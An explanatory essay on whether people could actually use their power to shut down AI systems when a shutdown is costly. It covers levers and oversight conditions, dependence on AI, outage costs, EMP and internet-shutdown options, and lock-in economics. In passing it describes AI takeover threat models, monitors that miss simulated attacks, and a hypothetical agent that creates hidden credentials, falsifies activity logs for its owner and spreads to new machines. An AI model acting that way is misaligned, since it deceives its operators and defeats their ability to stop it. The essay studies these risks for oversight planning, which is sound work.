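# Formal and usable power to shut down AI when a shutdown is very costly

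## Having an off switch and being able to use it

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is software that runs on machines people own, house and supply with electricity. People can therefore stop it in several ways, from closing a user's account to cutting the power to a building. Much public discussion of AI safety relies on this ability and assumes that somebody will switch off a system if it turns out to be dangerous.

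An off switch helps only if somebody is willing to use it in time. By the time the danger appears, banks, hospitals or armies may rely on the system for work that nobody else can do, and experts may disagree about whether there is any danger. An official who has the switch and the authority to use it may then decide to wait. The problem is most serious with misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Some researchers fear that such systems could one day take control from people permanently. If so, there is a point of no return, after which people can no longer prevent the catastrophe, whether or not they notice that they have passed it.

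A lever is any way for people to stop or restrict an AI system. People have formal leverage when they have a lever and the technical ability and legal authority to use it. They have usable leverage when the people in charge would pull the lever in time, given the cost of doing so and the evidence they have.

A caretaker of a block of forty flats has the key to the boiler room and the right to shut the boiler down. One Friday night in January, a tenant reports a strange noise from it. The last inspector thought a valve might be worn, but the one before him thought it was fine. If the caretaker shuts the boiler down, forty households will have no heat until an engineer comes on Monday, and all of them will complain to him. So he leaves it on. He has full formal leverage over the boiler but, that night, no usable leverage. If each flat had an electric heater, his formal leverage would be the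 same, but he would probably turn the boiler off. The heaters are a fallback. For an AI system, a fallback is the people, procedures and equipment that could do its work if it stopped.

### The levers

The strongest AI models mostly run in data centres, and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can end access for one user, one company or a whole country, or withdraw a model from all customers. A full shutdown stops every copy of the model that the developer controls, including those its own staff run.

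The operator of a data centre can disconnect it from the network or cut its power, and the electricity company or the state may be able to do the same from outside. Cutting the power stops the model, while disconnecting the data centre leaves the model running but unable to reach anyone. Either measure usually interrupts other work the data centre is doing.

People with no off switch of their own can still refuse to cooperate. Workers can decline to run power stations, chip factories and data centres, and customers can stop buying. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists strikes, boycotts and the choice of an employer among the ways people deliberately steer an economy. It adds that in politics, governments depend on citizens' taxes, and soldiers and police can refuse orders.

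Refusing to work or buy rarely achieves much when one person does it alone. If one of an AI company's ten million subscribers cancels, that person loses the whole service, while the company loses only a ten-millionth of its subscriptions. Each subscriber would be better off if others cancelled instead. A boycott therefore needs organisation, so that people know whether others will join and have a reason not to drop out. Strikes have the same problem, since strikers give up their wages, but a small group can have great power if nobody else can do its job.

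How soon a strike takes effect also depends on where the strikers work. A data centre that loses its electricity shuts down once its backup generators run out of fuel. A strike in the chip factories would take far longer to have that effect, because data centres could keep using the processors they already have. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term consequences of AI, estimates that these processors last about five to seven years.

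### What a successful shutdown requires

For any of these levers to do its job, six conditions have to hold, roughly in this order:

1. The lever works: pulling it stops the dangerous activity, wherever that activity is going on.
2. Somebody has the authority to pull it.
3. That person learns of the danger in time.
4. That person accepts the cost.
5. The people who receive the order carry it out.
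6. The system stays off until people have dealt with the danger.

Formal leverage consists of a working off switch and the authority to use it. Usable leverage requires all six conditions on the list. If, for illustration, each condition held 90% of the time once the earlier ones were met, all six would hold only about 53% of the time.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process it is part of. Several copies of a model may be running in different companies and countries, and other software and people may go on acting on the model's earlier output. Switching off the original still helps, but it does not undo what has already spread. Stopping the whole process may take several authorities acting together, since no single one has power over all the places involved.

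Danger can also be hard to notice. Testers can miss behaviour that appears only once a system is in real use, and AI systems can make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to inspect them all. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that an automatic limit can trigger a shutdown in response to a warning signal, before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Such a limit also lets people weigh the cost of a shutdown when they install it, rather than during a crisis. They might still remove the limit once it began to interrupt profitable work.

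A shutdown order can fail after someone gives it. The technicians may doubt it, or a foreign operator may refuse to obey. If much of an army or a bureaucracy runs on automated systems, its leaders' instructions could have no effect. Even a successful shutdown has to be sustained. Customers will press for a restart from the first day, while the evidence that justified stopping may not have become any clearer.

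Sienicki and Sienicki try to express the whole capacity for intervention as a function of six things: whether people can locate the dangerous process, observe it and isolate it, whether anyone has effective authority, how far important functions depend on the system, and how much independent fallback exists. They say they do not know the form of the function and have no unit to measure it in, so it is in effect a checklist. It is still useful because it includes dependence and fallback as well as the switches. A government could improve every switch it has and still become less able to intervene if dependence grew faster.

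### The case that people keep their leverage

On the hopeful view, people will keep leverage over misaligned AI until late in any takeover, because until then the AI will depend on electricity and hardware that people supply. The claim about physical dependence is well founded. AI Impacts argued for it in response to the suggestion that a hostile AI might kill everyone at once without warning. People run the power stations and make the spare parts. The supply chain for advanced processors is among the most complicated ever built, with only a few firms at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge is held only by engineers who learned it on the job. An AI that killed these people would soon lose the machines it runs on.

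AI Impacts considers several objections. A very capable AI might work out how to do all of this itself, but it could not be sure of success without practice, and people would spot an AI running its own chip factory much more easily than one hiding its intentions. It might instead coerce or persuade the people with the right skills, but there are a great many of them, scattered across the world. It might not care about its own survival, but then it presumably lacks long-term goals and would have less reason to seize power. One reader objected that the argument doesn't treat these obstacles as problems the AI would try to solve, and so leaves out partial ways around them. That seems a fair criticism of the details, but the AI would still need electricity.

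Estimates differ on how long AI will need humans. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, used her newsletter Planned Obsolescence to propose the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, which could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human died. She thought it might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with fifty years as his middle estimate. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, they differ mainly over robots. Lee doubts that anyone will soon build robot hands as good as human ones, or robots that run for years without costly repairs. Cotra thinks robots mostly lack good enough AI to control them, and she expects that AI to improve quickly.

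Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people, and Lee did not object. So even on her short forecast, people keep the physical means to stop AI for some years. She would like someone to work out the number properly and track it as it falls, because AI needs something close to the consent of whole societies while it depends on tens of millions of people. Once it depends on only a few thousand, a small group of coerced or willing helpers might be enough. Lee thinks that point is far off, because the economy is full of jobs that need someone on site, such as those at a mine in Chile.

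The weak point in the hopeful view is its assumption that people would withhold electricity and chips from an AI that depends on them. Human leverage requires this, and nothing about supply chains establishes it. AI Impacts show only that an AI would be foolish to kill the people it needs. Cotra herself allows that AI systems might take over and keep firm control while still depending on people for important physical tasks. Likewise, every government in history has depended on the people who grew its food, and plenty of unpopular ones lasted for generations because the farmers could not organise and had to eat too.

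### When people depend on the AI as well

Sceptics of the hopeful view can accept all its claims about power and hardware. They reply that people also come to need the AI, and so become unwilling to accept the harm from a shutdown long before the switch stops working.

The argument that people could have an off switch for AI and still be unable to use it has circulated among AI safety researchers since about 2019, at first mostly as scenarios. In a typical one, companies hand over their factories, investments and logistics to AI systems because the systems do the work better, and armies later do the same. People grow richer, but many are also frightened because each year they understand less of what the systems are doing. For a long time they could still stop, leaving the new factories idle while experts investigate. But no country can do this alone without falling behind its rivals, and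 nobody can point to a definite harm, so the factories keep running. In some versions, engineers fix small failures so quickly that no accident grows large enough to force a decision.

The scenarios show that such a sequence of events is coherent, but they cannot show that it is likely. They depend a good deal on the assumption that rival countries will not agree to stop together. If the countries did agree, each would lose much less by stopping. The scenarios give reasons why an agreement would be hard to reach, but little reason to think it impossible.

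On the podcast AXRP (2021), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described the endpoint of this process. He imagined people delegating their work to something like 100 billion AI employees, and argued that they would eventually be unable to reverse the change, because they would have no other options and the system could clearly stop them. These are different failures, though he presented them as parts of one predicament. People with no other options still have an off switch but can't accept the consequences of using it, while people whom the system can stop no longer have a switch at all. Only the lack of options bears on usable leverage, and Christiano's argument doesn't specify how many years might separate the two losses. If they happened together, the hopeful view would be roughly right about the timing.

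In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that the date that matters is when people concerned about AI risk lose the ability to reduce it much, which might come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, fairly weak and narrow AI systems have spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition defeats every attempt to slow their development or keep them out of positions of power. He also allowed that people might lose their influence gradually over several years rather than on a single date. He is right that the last chance to act can come before the disaster. However, he only assumes for the sake of the example that commercial interests would win, and he offers no evidence of how often they do.

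AI safety writers use the word "un-unpluggability" for whatever makes a system hard to switch off. Other people's reliance on the system is one of several factors it covers, any of which might be enough to prevent a shutdown. A system may also gain power too fast for anyone to react, or too quietly for anyone to notice. It may run in so many places, or multiply so easily, that no single switch can turn it off. It may have defences, ranging from hacking tools to legal protection.

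Unlike the other obstacles, dependence requires no cunning from the AI. It arises from ordinary commerce, since every developer would like its customers to find its product indispensable. People who would lose a livelihood, a convenience, or a chatbot they regard as a friend have a reason to resist a shutdown, so it becomes unclear who "we" refers to in "we can always unplug it". Dependence is therefore a plausible obstacle, and perhaps the earliest to appear, but a list of obstacles doesn't show how much dependence it would take to block a shutdown.

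*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how shutting down AI might become more costly. Firms that let AI guide their decisions outcompete those that don't. Once AI sets the pace of business, the remaining firms need more AI just to keep up. People lose the skills they would need to take the work back, and eventually nobody can separate essential services from the AI without risking collapse. The paper compares the result to the power grid, which a society can shut off only at immense cost.

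A familiar incentive supports the competitive part of this argument, but the claim that the entanglement becomes irreversible is only asserted. They give no figures for the cost of stopping and no estimate of how fast it rises. Their comparison also slightly supports the other side. Grid operators do black out whole districts when the alternative is to lose the entire network, so a very high cost does not always prevent a partial shutdown.

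The same strategy includes deterrence by sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think a state could fairly easily disrupt a rival's AI project by hacking it or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres. On their account, then, AI systems can still be physically stopped, but their owners become less willing to stop them. A foreign attacker would bear much less of the harm and might not share the owner's reluctance, although whether anyone would believe its threat is a separate question.

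Kulveit and colleagues use "gradual disempowerment" to mean a loss of human influence through many small, sensible-looking replacements of people by AI, with no sudden seizure of power. They argue that economies and governments now serve human needs tolerably well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but largely because they cannot function without human labour. In the figures they use, wages and other payments for labour come to about 60% of US national output, and consumer spending to about 70%. Those shares roughly indicate how much people could withhold.

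AI then weakens each form of refusal. A strike loses its force when AI can do the strikers' work. A boycott matters less when households account for a smaller part of total spending. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need of its citizens' goodwill, and one with automated police and soldiers need not worry that they will refuse an order. The best evidence comes from rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and tend to answer less to their citizens. They are real evidence that dependence on people restrains governments, but only indirect evidence about AI. Kulveit and colleagues give no date by which any of this should have happened, and they call for new statistics, such as AI's share of national output, that would show whether it is happening. They are most confident that the loss would be effectively permanent, which is the claim they have the least evidence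 for.

The two arguments from 2025 describe different changes, though they are easy to confuse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe people who depend on AI too much to stop it, while Kulveit and colleagues describe an economy that uses so little human labor that a strike would hardly affect it. Both could happen in the same society, leaving people with official off switches that are too harmful to use and no effective way to strike. The hopeful view is vulnerable to both problems because it assumes that AI's dependence on people will not change and ignores people's dependence on AI.

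Sienicki and Sienicki make a more cautious version of the reply. They write that an organisation may keep its legal authority and physical access to a system, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They do not think this is inevitable. Independent fallbacks, staff who still know how to do the work, and rehearsed switchover procedures can all make a shutdown less disruptive. This version is easier to defend than a claim of irreversible entanglement, because it makes the disruption depend partly on preparations that people can make or neglect. It too rests on reasoning, without measurements of how disruptive a shutdown would be. None of these works specifies how likely a catastrophe would have to be to justify a shutdown.

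### Models that anyone can download

For some models, nobody controls all the copies, although both the hopeful view and the reply to it assume that somebody does. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and some developers publish them for anyone to download. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission or knowledge. The developer can stop offering the download and stop running its own copies, but it cannot recall the copies other people have.

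When anyone can download a model, no one has even formal power to shut down all of its copies, though people still have that power over particular copies. A cloud company can close the account of a customer who runs one. A government can forbid the model and cut the power to a data centre that hosts it. To stop every copy, officials would first have to find them all, in every country where someone had saved the file. Smaller models can run on a single home computer, so some of those copies could be in private houses.

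## What else stops when AI is stopped

Most ways of stopping an AI system stop other things too. If a power company cuts off a district to shut down one data centre, the traffic lights and the dialysis clinic lose power as well. A shutdown's collateral cost is the harm it does to people and services other than its target. This cost varies enormously between shutdown methods, depending mainly on who else relies on what is switched off.

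*AI Kill Switches*, by Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, was published in November 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. It divides the technology into intervention levels, which run from chips and power supplies to the software and communications through which an AI acts. Every level has at least one intervention owner, who has the technical control to carry out an order and may be a cloud company or an electricity supplier rather than the developer. The owner can choose among intervention actions, some precise and some blunt. A network operator could block a single internet address or break the connections between many, and data centre staff could disconnect one chip or the whole building.

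Stopping AI through software can disrupt far more people than physically disconnecting hardware. A developer could interrupt the work of millions by withdrawing a popular model with a few keystrokes, while unplugging a chip may affect nobody.

### From one account to the wider network

The narrowest shutdown controls affect one user or one task. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from the software company MuleSoft that stops agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending emails or editing code. An operator can halt one request, one session, one agent or a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs to keep working.

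Switching off an account is quick, so most of the delay comes from deciding to do it. At OpenAI, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the agent unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Switching off an account harms only the account holder and the people it serves, but that harm could still be serious if the holder were an ambulance service.

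Withdrawing one model from everyone is technically simple if the developer controls the servers, but outsiders may struggle to get it done. The campaign group ControlAI warns in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that people at another company who notice a problem could need hours, days or longer to reach the right person and persuade them. Withdrawal also cuts off the model's other users, few of whom will have had anything to do with the danger. They lose less if they can easily switch to another model.

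Officials sometimes seek a narrow restriction but cause a broader shutdown. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI developer Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check nationality on that scale, so the order became in practice a worldwide shutdown, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

Stopping everything one developer runs has still wider effects. Customers can't switch back to the company's older model, and neither can the developer's own staff. Anthropic, for example, uses AI to monitor other AI for sabotage. If it stopped all its models, its investigators would have to work without those monitors unless they had another company's model ready.

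Shutting down a whole data centre should be easy if its operator is willing and reachable. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, quotes Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, who thinks a local cut-off is probably technically trivial, since somebody just unplugs a cable. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that a court order could compel a reluctant operator, but only after a delay. Data centres often rent space to many companies, so a shutdown aimed at one firm's AI might also take down another tenant's payroll.

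Cutting the site's network connections from outside means dealing with several private companies, including the carriers whose cables run into the building. Colgan and colleagues point out that missing a single path would leave the AI connected to the outside world. The carriers' other customers could lose their connections in the meantime.

Colgan and colleagues rank cutting grid power last of six responses because it is the least precise and the costliest. The electricity company, the grid operator or the government would have to act, and everybody on the same supply would lose power. The data centre itself might keep running, because its backup generators can take over within seconds. In two recent cases, generators kept data centres running after the grid connection failed. *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* (Hale, 2026) reports that in July 2026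 the department told East Coast data centres to use their generators so that residents could have more grid power for air conditioning.

Some AI data centres hardly need the grid. In *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney describes a SpaceXAI site where dozens of temporary gas turbines power the expansion. If officials cut the grid supply around such a site, they could black out its neighbours and leave the AI running.

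Disconnecting only the data centres can also disturb the grid. Power stations have to match demand constantly, and when a very large customer suddenly disconnects, they produce too much until they adjust. ZURB's *the grid just told data centers it might pull the plug* describes what happened when a power line failed outside Washington. Data centres using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power within about 30 seconds, and lights flickered from Virginia to Chicago. The source is a web design company's newsletter, not a grid operator's report, but the mechanism is well understood. An order to shut down many data centres would have to stagger the disconnections.

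### Shared machines and long supply chains

A cloud company rents out computers and keeps its costs down by having customers share them. One server may do work for several customers, who also share the systems that check passwords, store data and direct traffic. A large AI model runs across many machines. Turning off one of them may not stop the model, since the others take over its work, while turning off all of them disrupts the company's other customers.

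Withdrawing a model can also disrupt organisations that have no contract with its developer. Suppose a hospital buys dictation software from a small company, which rents the developer's language model through a cloud provider. If the developer withdraws the model, the hospital's doctors lose their dictation software, though the hospital may not know which model it was using. If a developer has 1,000 business customers and each serves 200 organisations, a withdrawal could affect up to 200,000 organisations, or fewer if some are served by more than one of those customers.

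No official could list beforehand everything that would stop if AI were shut down. Each company knows its own suppliers and customers but rarely those two steps away, so anyone estimating the collateral damage during an emergency would largely be guessing. In *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, McEachran (2026) therefore tells organisations to prepare their own plans for a shutdown, which they can do without knowing the whole chain.

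### What large outages cost

Accidental outages give some idea of what happens when a widely shared system stops without warning. In the best-known case, on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to software that runs deep inside Windows. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed, less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and systems at banks and broadcasters went down.

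Parametrix, a firm that models and insures cloud outages, estimated the direct losses of the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion. Health care and banking together bore more than half. The estimate comes from a model, not from losses the companies reported. It also excludes smaller firms and the rest of the world, so the full cost was probably a good deal higher.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but recovery took days because technicians had to repair many of the crashed machines by hand. Recovery from a deliberate AI shutdown could also be slow. Staff would need to check what had failed in the meantime, clear the backlog and restart systems in the right order, so a one-hour stop might disrupt work for much longer than an hour.

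Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud company, had an outage on 20 October 2025 that lasted about fifteen hours. It began in Northern Virginia with an error in the address records for one database service and spread to other services that relied on that database. The outage disrupted messaging apps, games, payment services and some British banks and government websites. The risk modelling firm CyberCube estimated insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. Even the top of that range leaves out a lot, because insurance against this kind of interruption usually pays nothing for the first several hours.

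Unleash, a company that sells tools for switching software features off, describes two similar cloud failures. Google Cloud went down worldwide in 2025 after a routine change, and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of websites, later had a five-hour outage after a configuration update. Unleash blames the lack of a quick way to turn off the faulty code. Although it has a product to sell, it is right that a precise off switch can prevent a much larger stoppage.

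These outages are imperfect guides to the cost of an AI shutdown. None of them specifically stopped AI, and in all of them engineers were trying to restore service as fast as they could. Officials who shut down a dangerous model would keep it off until they understood the danger, which might take weeks. But they could sometimes give users a few hours' warning, which CrowdStrike's customers did not get. The outages support the claim that the failure of one shared component can stop work in many industries at once. They are little help in predicting the cost of a month-long shutdown, because losses may not grow in proportion to time.

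### Pricing a blackout

Economists' standard method for calculating the cost of a blackout is to multiply the amount of electricity not supplied by the value of lost load, which is the amount customers lose for each unit of electricity they wanted and did not receive. Researchers estimate this value by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by comparing what businesses produce with the electricity they use.

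The value of lost load is far above the price on an electricity bill. An average American customer pays roughly $130 for a megawatt-hour, which is about what 800 American homes use in an hour. Losing a megawatt-hour in a long outage costs about $10,000 to $15,000, because so much other activity depends on electricity.

The *Loss of Control Playbook* from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research applies this method to a fictional disaster in which AI systems running the grid cause widespread blackouts. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) assume that between 5% and 15% of electricity demand in the United States and the European Union goes unmet for three months. Their calculation runs as follows:

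1. The United States and the EU together use about 6,570 terawatt-hours a year, or some 1,640 in three months.
2. At the low end, 5% of that is about 82 terawatt-hours, which is 82 million megawatt-hours. At $10,000 each, the loss is $0.82 trillion.
3. At the high end, 15% is about 246 million megawatt-hours. At $15,000 each, the loss is $3.69 trillion.
4. The midpoint is $2.26 trillion.

(The playbook prints the low figure as $0.82 billion, but its own midpoint is correct only if that says trillion.)

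The weakest step is the value per megawatt-hour, which comes from outages of 8 to 16 hours. Stix and colleagues treat three months of rolling blackouts as a long series of these. This could overstate the losses, because people would buy generators and move their work to hours when the power was on. It could also understate them, because food supplies or hospitals might break down in ways that a short outage does not reveal.

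Customers lose about as much from a power cut that officials order as from an accidental blackout like the one in that scenario, so the same method can estimate the loss. Suppose officials cut power for one day to a region that uses 10 gigawatts, in order to stop an AI system there. The region would go without 240,000 megawatt-hours, and at the same values the loss would be $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion. That is somewhat less than Parametrix's figure for the CrowdStrike failure.

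The value of lost load is not much use for narrower shutdown measures, because it puts the same price on a megawatt-hour in every data centre, whether the computers there are recommending videos or analysing X-rays. Estimating the cost of withdrawing a model would require knowing what people were using it for and what they could do instead.

Stix and colleagues also estimate the cost of something closer to a full shutdown. In their scenario, AI systems run much of the world's production and people physically stop them, causing decades of economic dislocation. They compare this to the Great Depression, when world output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932. The same fall from 2025 output of $111.3 trillion would be $16.7 trillion. They call this figure extremely conservative because it reflects three bad years rather than decades. However, the calculation only estimates what a depression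 would cost today and provides no evidence on whether an AI shutdown would cause one.

### Stopping an AI that has spread worldwide

People consider much more drastic measures when they imagine a hostile AI with copies all over the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examined three that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. He assumed a threat so grave that a government would accept enormous damage to stop it, so the remaining question was whether the measures would work.

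One way to stop AI is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the walls of a data centre might protect the computers inside, and nobody could be sure of the effect without trying it. The pulse would seriously damage electricity networks, which people would need to fight whatever was left of the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for the start of an attack and retaliate.

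Shutting down the internet would not involve nuclear weapons, but Vermeer expects it to disrupt finance, public safety and the control of essential infrastructure, and to cause massive economic harm, which he does not estimate in dollars. The most practical target he finds is the domain name system, the directory that turns website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Twelve organisations run its central servers, and nine of them are based in the United States. But local copies of the directory would keep most websites reachable for about a day, and a capable AI could stay online after people lost access by using the numerical addresses directly.

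Physical disconnection would be harder to evade but also harder to carry out, because there are more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 active or planned undersea cables, besides satellites and private lines. Vermeer thinks that disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and important groups of cables could disrupt most but not all traffic. Any internet shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from the machines it was on, and organise that without the internet.

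The remaining option is to use other software against the AI. This could be a program that copies itself widely and uses up the computing power the AI needs, or a second AI built to find and delete the first. Vermeer thinks this would do less harm to infrastructure than the other two options and be more likely to succeed, but it is also the most speculative. The second AI might itself get out of control, and restrictions that prevented this might leave it too weak to delete the first.

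Vermeer concludes that the existing tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has already spread worldwide, and that planning and prevention matter more. His reasons are convincing for the options he examined. He deliberately left out local measures, and he notes that where authorities can identify specific targets, cutting power to a cluster of data centres would probably do less collateral damage than an electromagnetic pulse. His findings are therefore evidence against the most extreme measures, but they don't show how well intermediate ones would work.

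### Reach against cost

Narrow shutdowns do tolerable damage, but people need to know what to stop. In tests that Axios describes, Anthropic's monitors faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. They missed half of the attacks all ten times and caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the results don't measure how often the monitors fail in ordinary use. But they do show that a company could have a reliable way to stop each agent and still not know which one to stop.

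Colgan and colleagues give an invented but plausible example. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented machines. Over several weeks, the resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates extra credentials for itself and sends its owner false activity records. Closing the accounts the firm knows about would miss the ones the agent made. The original developer has no control over the adapted version. Shutting down the data centre would stop the agent if it had not copied itself elsewhere, but would also cut off the other companies that rent machines there.

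Broader shutdown methods reach more copies of an AI and more of the places it could hide, but they usually cause more collateral damage. A more harmful method does not always reach further, however. A regional blackout causes far more damage than shutting down one data centre, yet it would not stop an AI at a site with its own turbines. An internet shutdown would cause even more damage and might disrupt people more than the AI. Broad methods deserve serious consideration only if they stop something the AI cannot replace.

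Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive action, or combination of actions, that will halt the incident. In practice, that often means starting with a narrow action and trying a broader one if it fails. This is sensible as long as a failed attempt leaves time for another. Colgan and colleagues warn that some agents may be able to set themselves up on new machines faster than people can detect them and issue an order. Shutting down one account first might only give such an agent time to spread.

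Vermeer told Hall that companies have little incentive to use even a switch that is trivial to build, because stopping a system disrupts their operations and helps their competitors. The pressure to wait is greatest for broad shutdowns, which disrupt many more people. But waiting can make a broad shutdown necessary. Closing one account might be enough on the first day of an incident. A month later the same agent could be running in six data centres under borrowed names, and officials who had waited for clearer evidence would have to choose between shutting down all six and leaving the agent running.

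## Switching costs and lock-in to old systems

How much a shutdown hurts an AI system's users depends largely on what they can use instead, and how soon. A switching cost is whatever a user must spend or lose to move to another system or do without one. Economists have mostly studied the switching costs of customers who move from one seller to another. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, explains that these costs arise when a customer has made an investment specific to the current seller and would have to repeat it for a new one. For example, people who change banks have to close one account and open another, and people who change office software have to learn the new program.

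A business that has built its work around an AI model faces several switching costs at once if it replaces the model. It has to retrain its staff, and its programmers have to rewrite and test the software that connects the model to everything else. It may owe the old supplier money for leaving a contract early, and it may lose records or custom settings that the supplier holds. It will also make extra mistakes during the change. Economists call it lock-in when costs like these keep people using a system they would not choose if they were starting fresh.

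*Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) distinguishes learning costs from transactional costs. Someone who has learned two programs can go back to the old one at no extra cost, but someone who returns rented equipment and rents from another firm pays again to switch back. A temporary shutdown would make users switch twice, once when the system stops and once when it returns. They would incur the transactional costs both times but the learning costs only once, provided they had not forgotten the old way of working.

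Economists have theorized about switching costs far more than they have measured them. Farrell and Klemperer's survey includes a study of US federal agencies in the 1970s, which tended to buy mainframe computers from their previous supplier, even after accounting for other reasons the agency and supplier might suit each other. Another study put the cost of moving a Norwegian bank loan at about 4% of the loan. A third found that American households changed breakfast cereals as if each change cost them $3.43, more than the price of any of the brands. Changing cereals requires no retraining, so some of what these studies measure must be habit or taste. Farrell and Klemperer also observe that lock-in is seldom absolute.

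### When switching pays

A firm gains by switching if the benefits add up to more than the one-off cost. The benefits arrive over several years, and a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, so the firm has to discount them first. The online notebook *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the condition in this form. If switching brings G dollars a year for T years, costs C dollars once, and the yearly discount rate is r, the firm should switch when

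G/(1 + r) + G/(1 + r)² + … + G/(1 + r)^T > C

Suppose an insurer has rebuilt its claims department around one AI model, and an equally good rival would save it $1.5 million a year. Moving would cost $6 million:

- $1 million to retrain staff
- $2.5 million to rewrite and test software
- $0.5 million to leave the old contract early
- $0.5 million to recreate records that the old supplier holds
- $1.5 million in errors and delays during the change

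At a discount rate of 10%, five years of savings are worth $5.7 million today, which is too little for the insurer to switch. Ten years of savings would be worth $9.2 million, which would be enough. But AI models improve so quickly that the insurer may doubt that this rival will still be the better buy in two years, and two years of savings are worth only $2.6 million.

The saving needed to justify a switch depends heavily on how the insurer installed the model. If it had kept the model fairly separate from its other software, moving would have cost $1 million, and saving about $264,000 a year for five years would have justified the change. At $6 million, it needs to save nearly $1.6 million a year over the same period.

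The insurer's calculation leaves out harm the model might do to others. Suppose the present model, unlike its rival, has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage to outsiders. That averages $1 million a year, which raises the benefits of moving to $9.5 million over five years, well above the cost. An insurer that would not have to pay for the damage would still keep the present model, although an order to move would cost it only about $300,000 after savings. A regulator who knew these figures could easily decide to order the move, but only because an equally good rival exists.

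### Increasing returns and the keyboard

Switching is harder when a system becomes more useful as more people use it. Everyone may then stay with an old technology because nobody gains by switching alone, even though all would be better off if they switched together.

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market could get into this position by chance. In a simple version of his model, customers arrive one at a time in random order and choose between two new technologies, A and B. Half prefer A by 10 points and half prefer B by 10 points, but each technology becomes one point more attractive with every customer it gains. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. Once A happens to be more than 10 customers ahead, even people who prefer B choose A, and its lead can only grow. One technology will eventually get that far ahead, but nobody can know beforehand which. Klemperer describes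 this pattern as early instability followed by lock-in. The result depends on each technology continuing to become more attractive as it gains customers. If the benefit levels off early, both technologies can survive.

The usual example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) uses it to illustrate path dependence, in which distant and partly accidental events influence the eventual outcome. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew them. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936, but offices kept QWERTY. David cited US Navy experiments in which faster typing on Dvorak's keyboard repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work (quoted in Jane Takes On History, *Battle of the Keys*, 2021).

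The Navy figure is hard to reconcile with the theory. If retraining paid for itself in ten days, any large employer could have profited by retraining its own typists, whatever other offices did. Either employers ignored an easy profit for decades or the figure was wrong. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *The Fable of the Keys*, reviewed typing experiments, ergonomic studies and the early competition between keyboards. They found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak's design and concluded that it is about as good as any alternative. By then the story had spread widely. Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) mentions a Harvard Law Review article that used the keyboard to argue that luck alone decides which products win. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still treat QWERTY's inferiority as a misconception that needs correcting.

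Klemperer defends the theory without relying on Dvorak's keyboard. He points out that in the 1800s there was clearly some chance that a better layout would appear later, and that it is hard to see what could have persuaded the first typists to wait for it. The market therefore did not properly test whether waiting would have been worthwhile. He adds that Liebowitz and Margolis's broader doubts about the importance of such effects are probably a minority view. David later argued in *Path Dependence and the Quest for Historical Economics* that path dependence is neither necessary nor sufficient for a market to fail. So a technology's long survival does not show that people are stuck with the wrong one, and predictions of harmful lock-in to AI need better evidence than the keyboard example.

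Liebowitz and Margolis's objection is less reassuring about AI than it may seem because it concerns customers stuck with a poor product. A dangerous AI model could be the best product available to each of its users while mostly endangering other people. Those users would resist a shutdown even if they could switch easily, because they would still choose the same model.

### Replacements that governments have attempted

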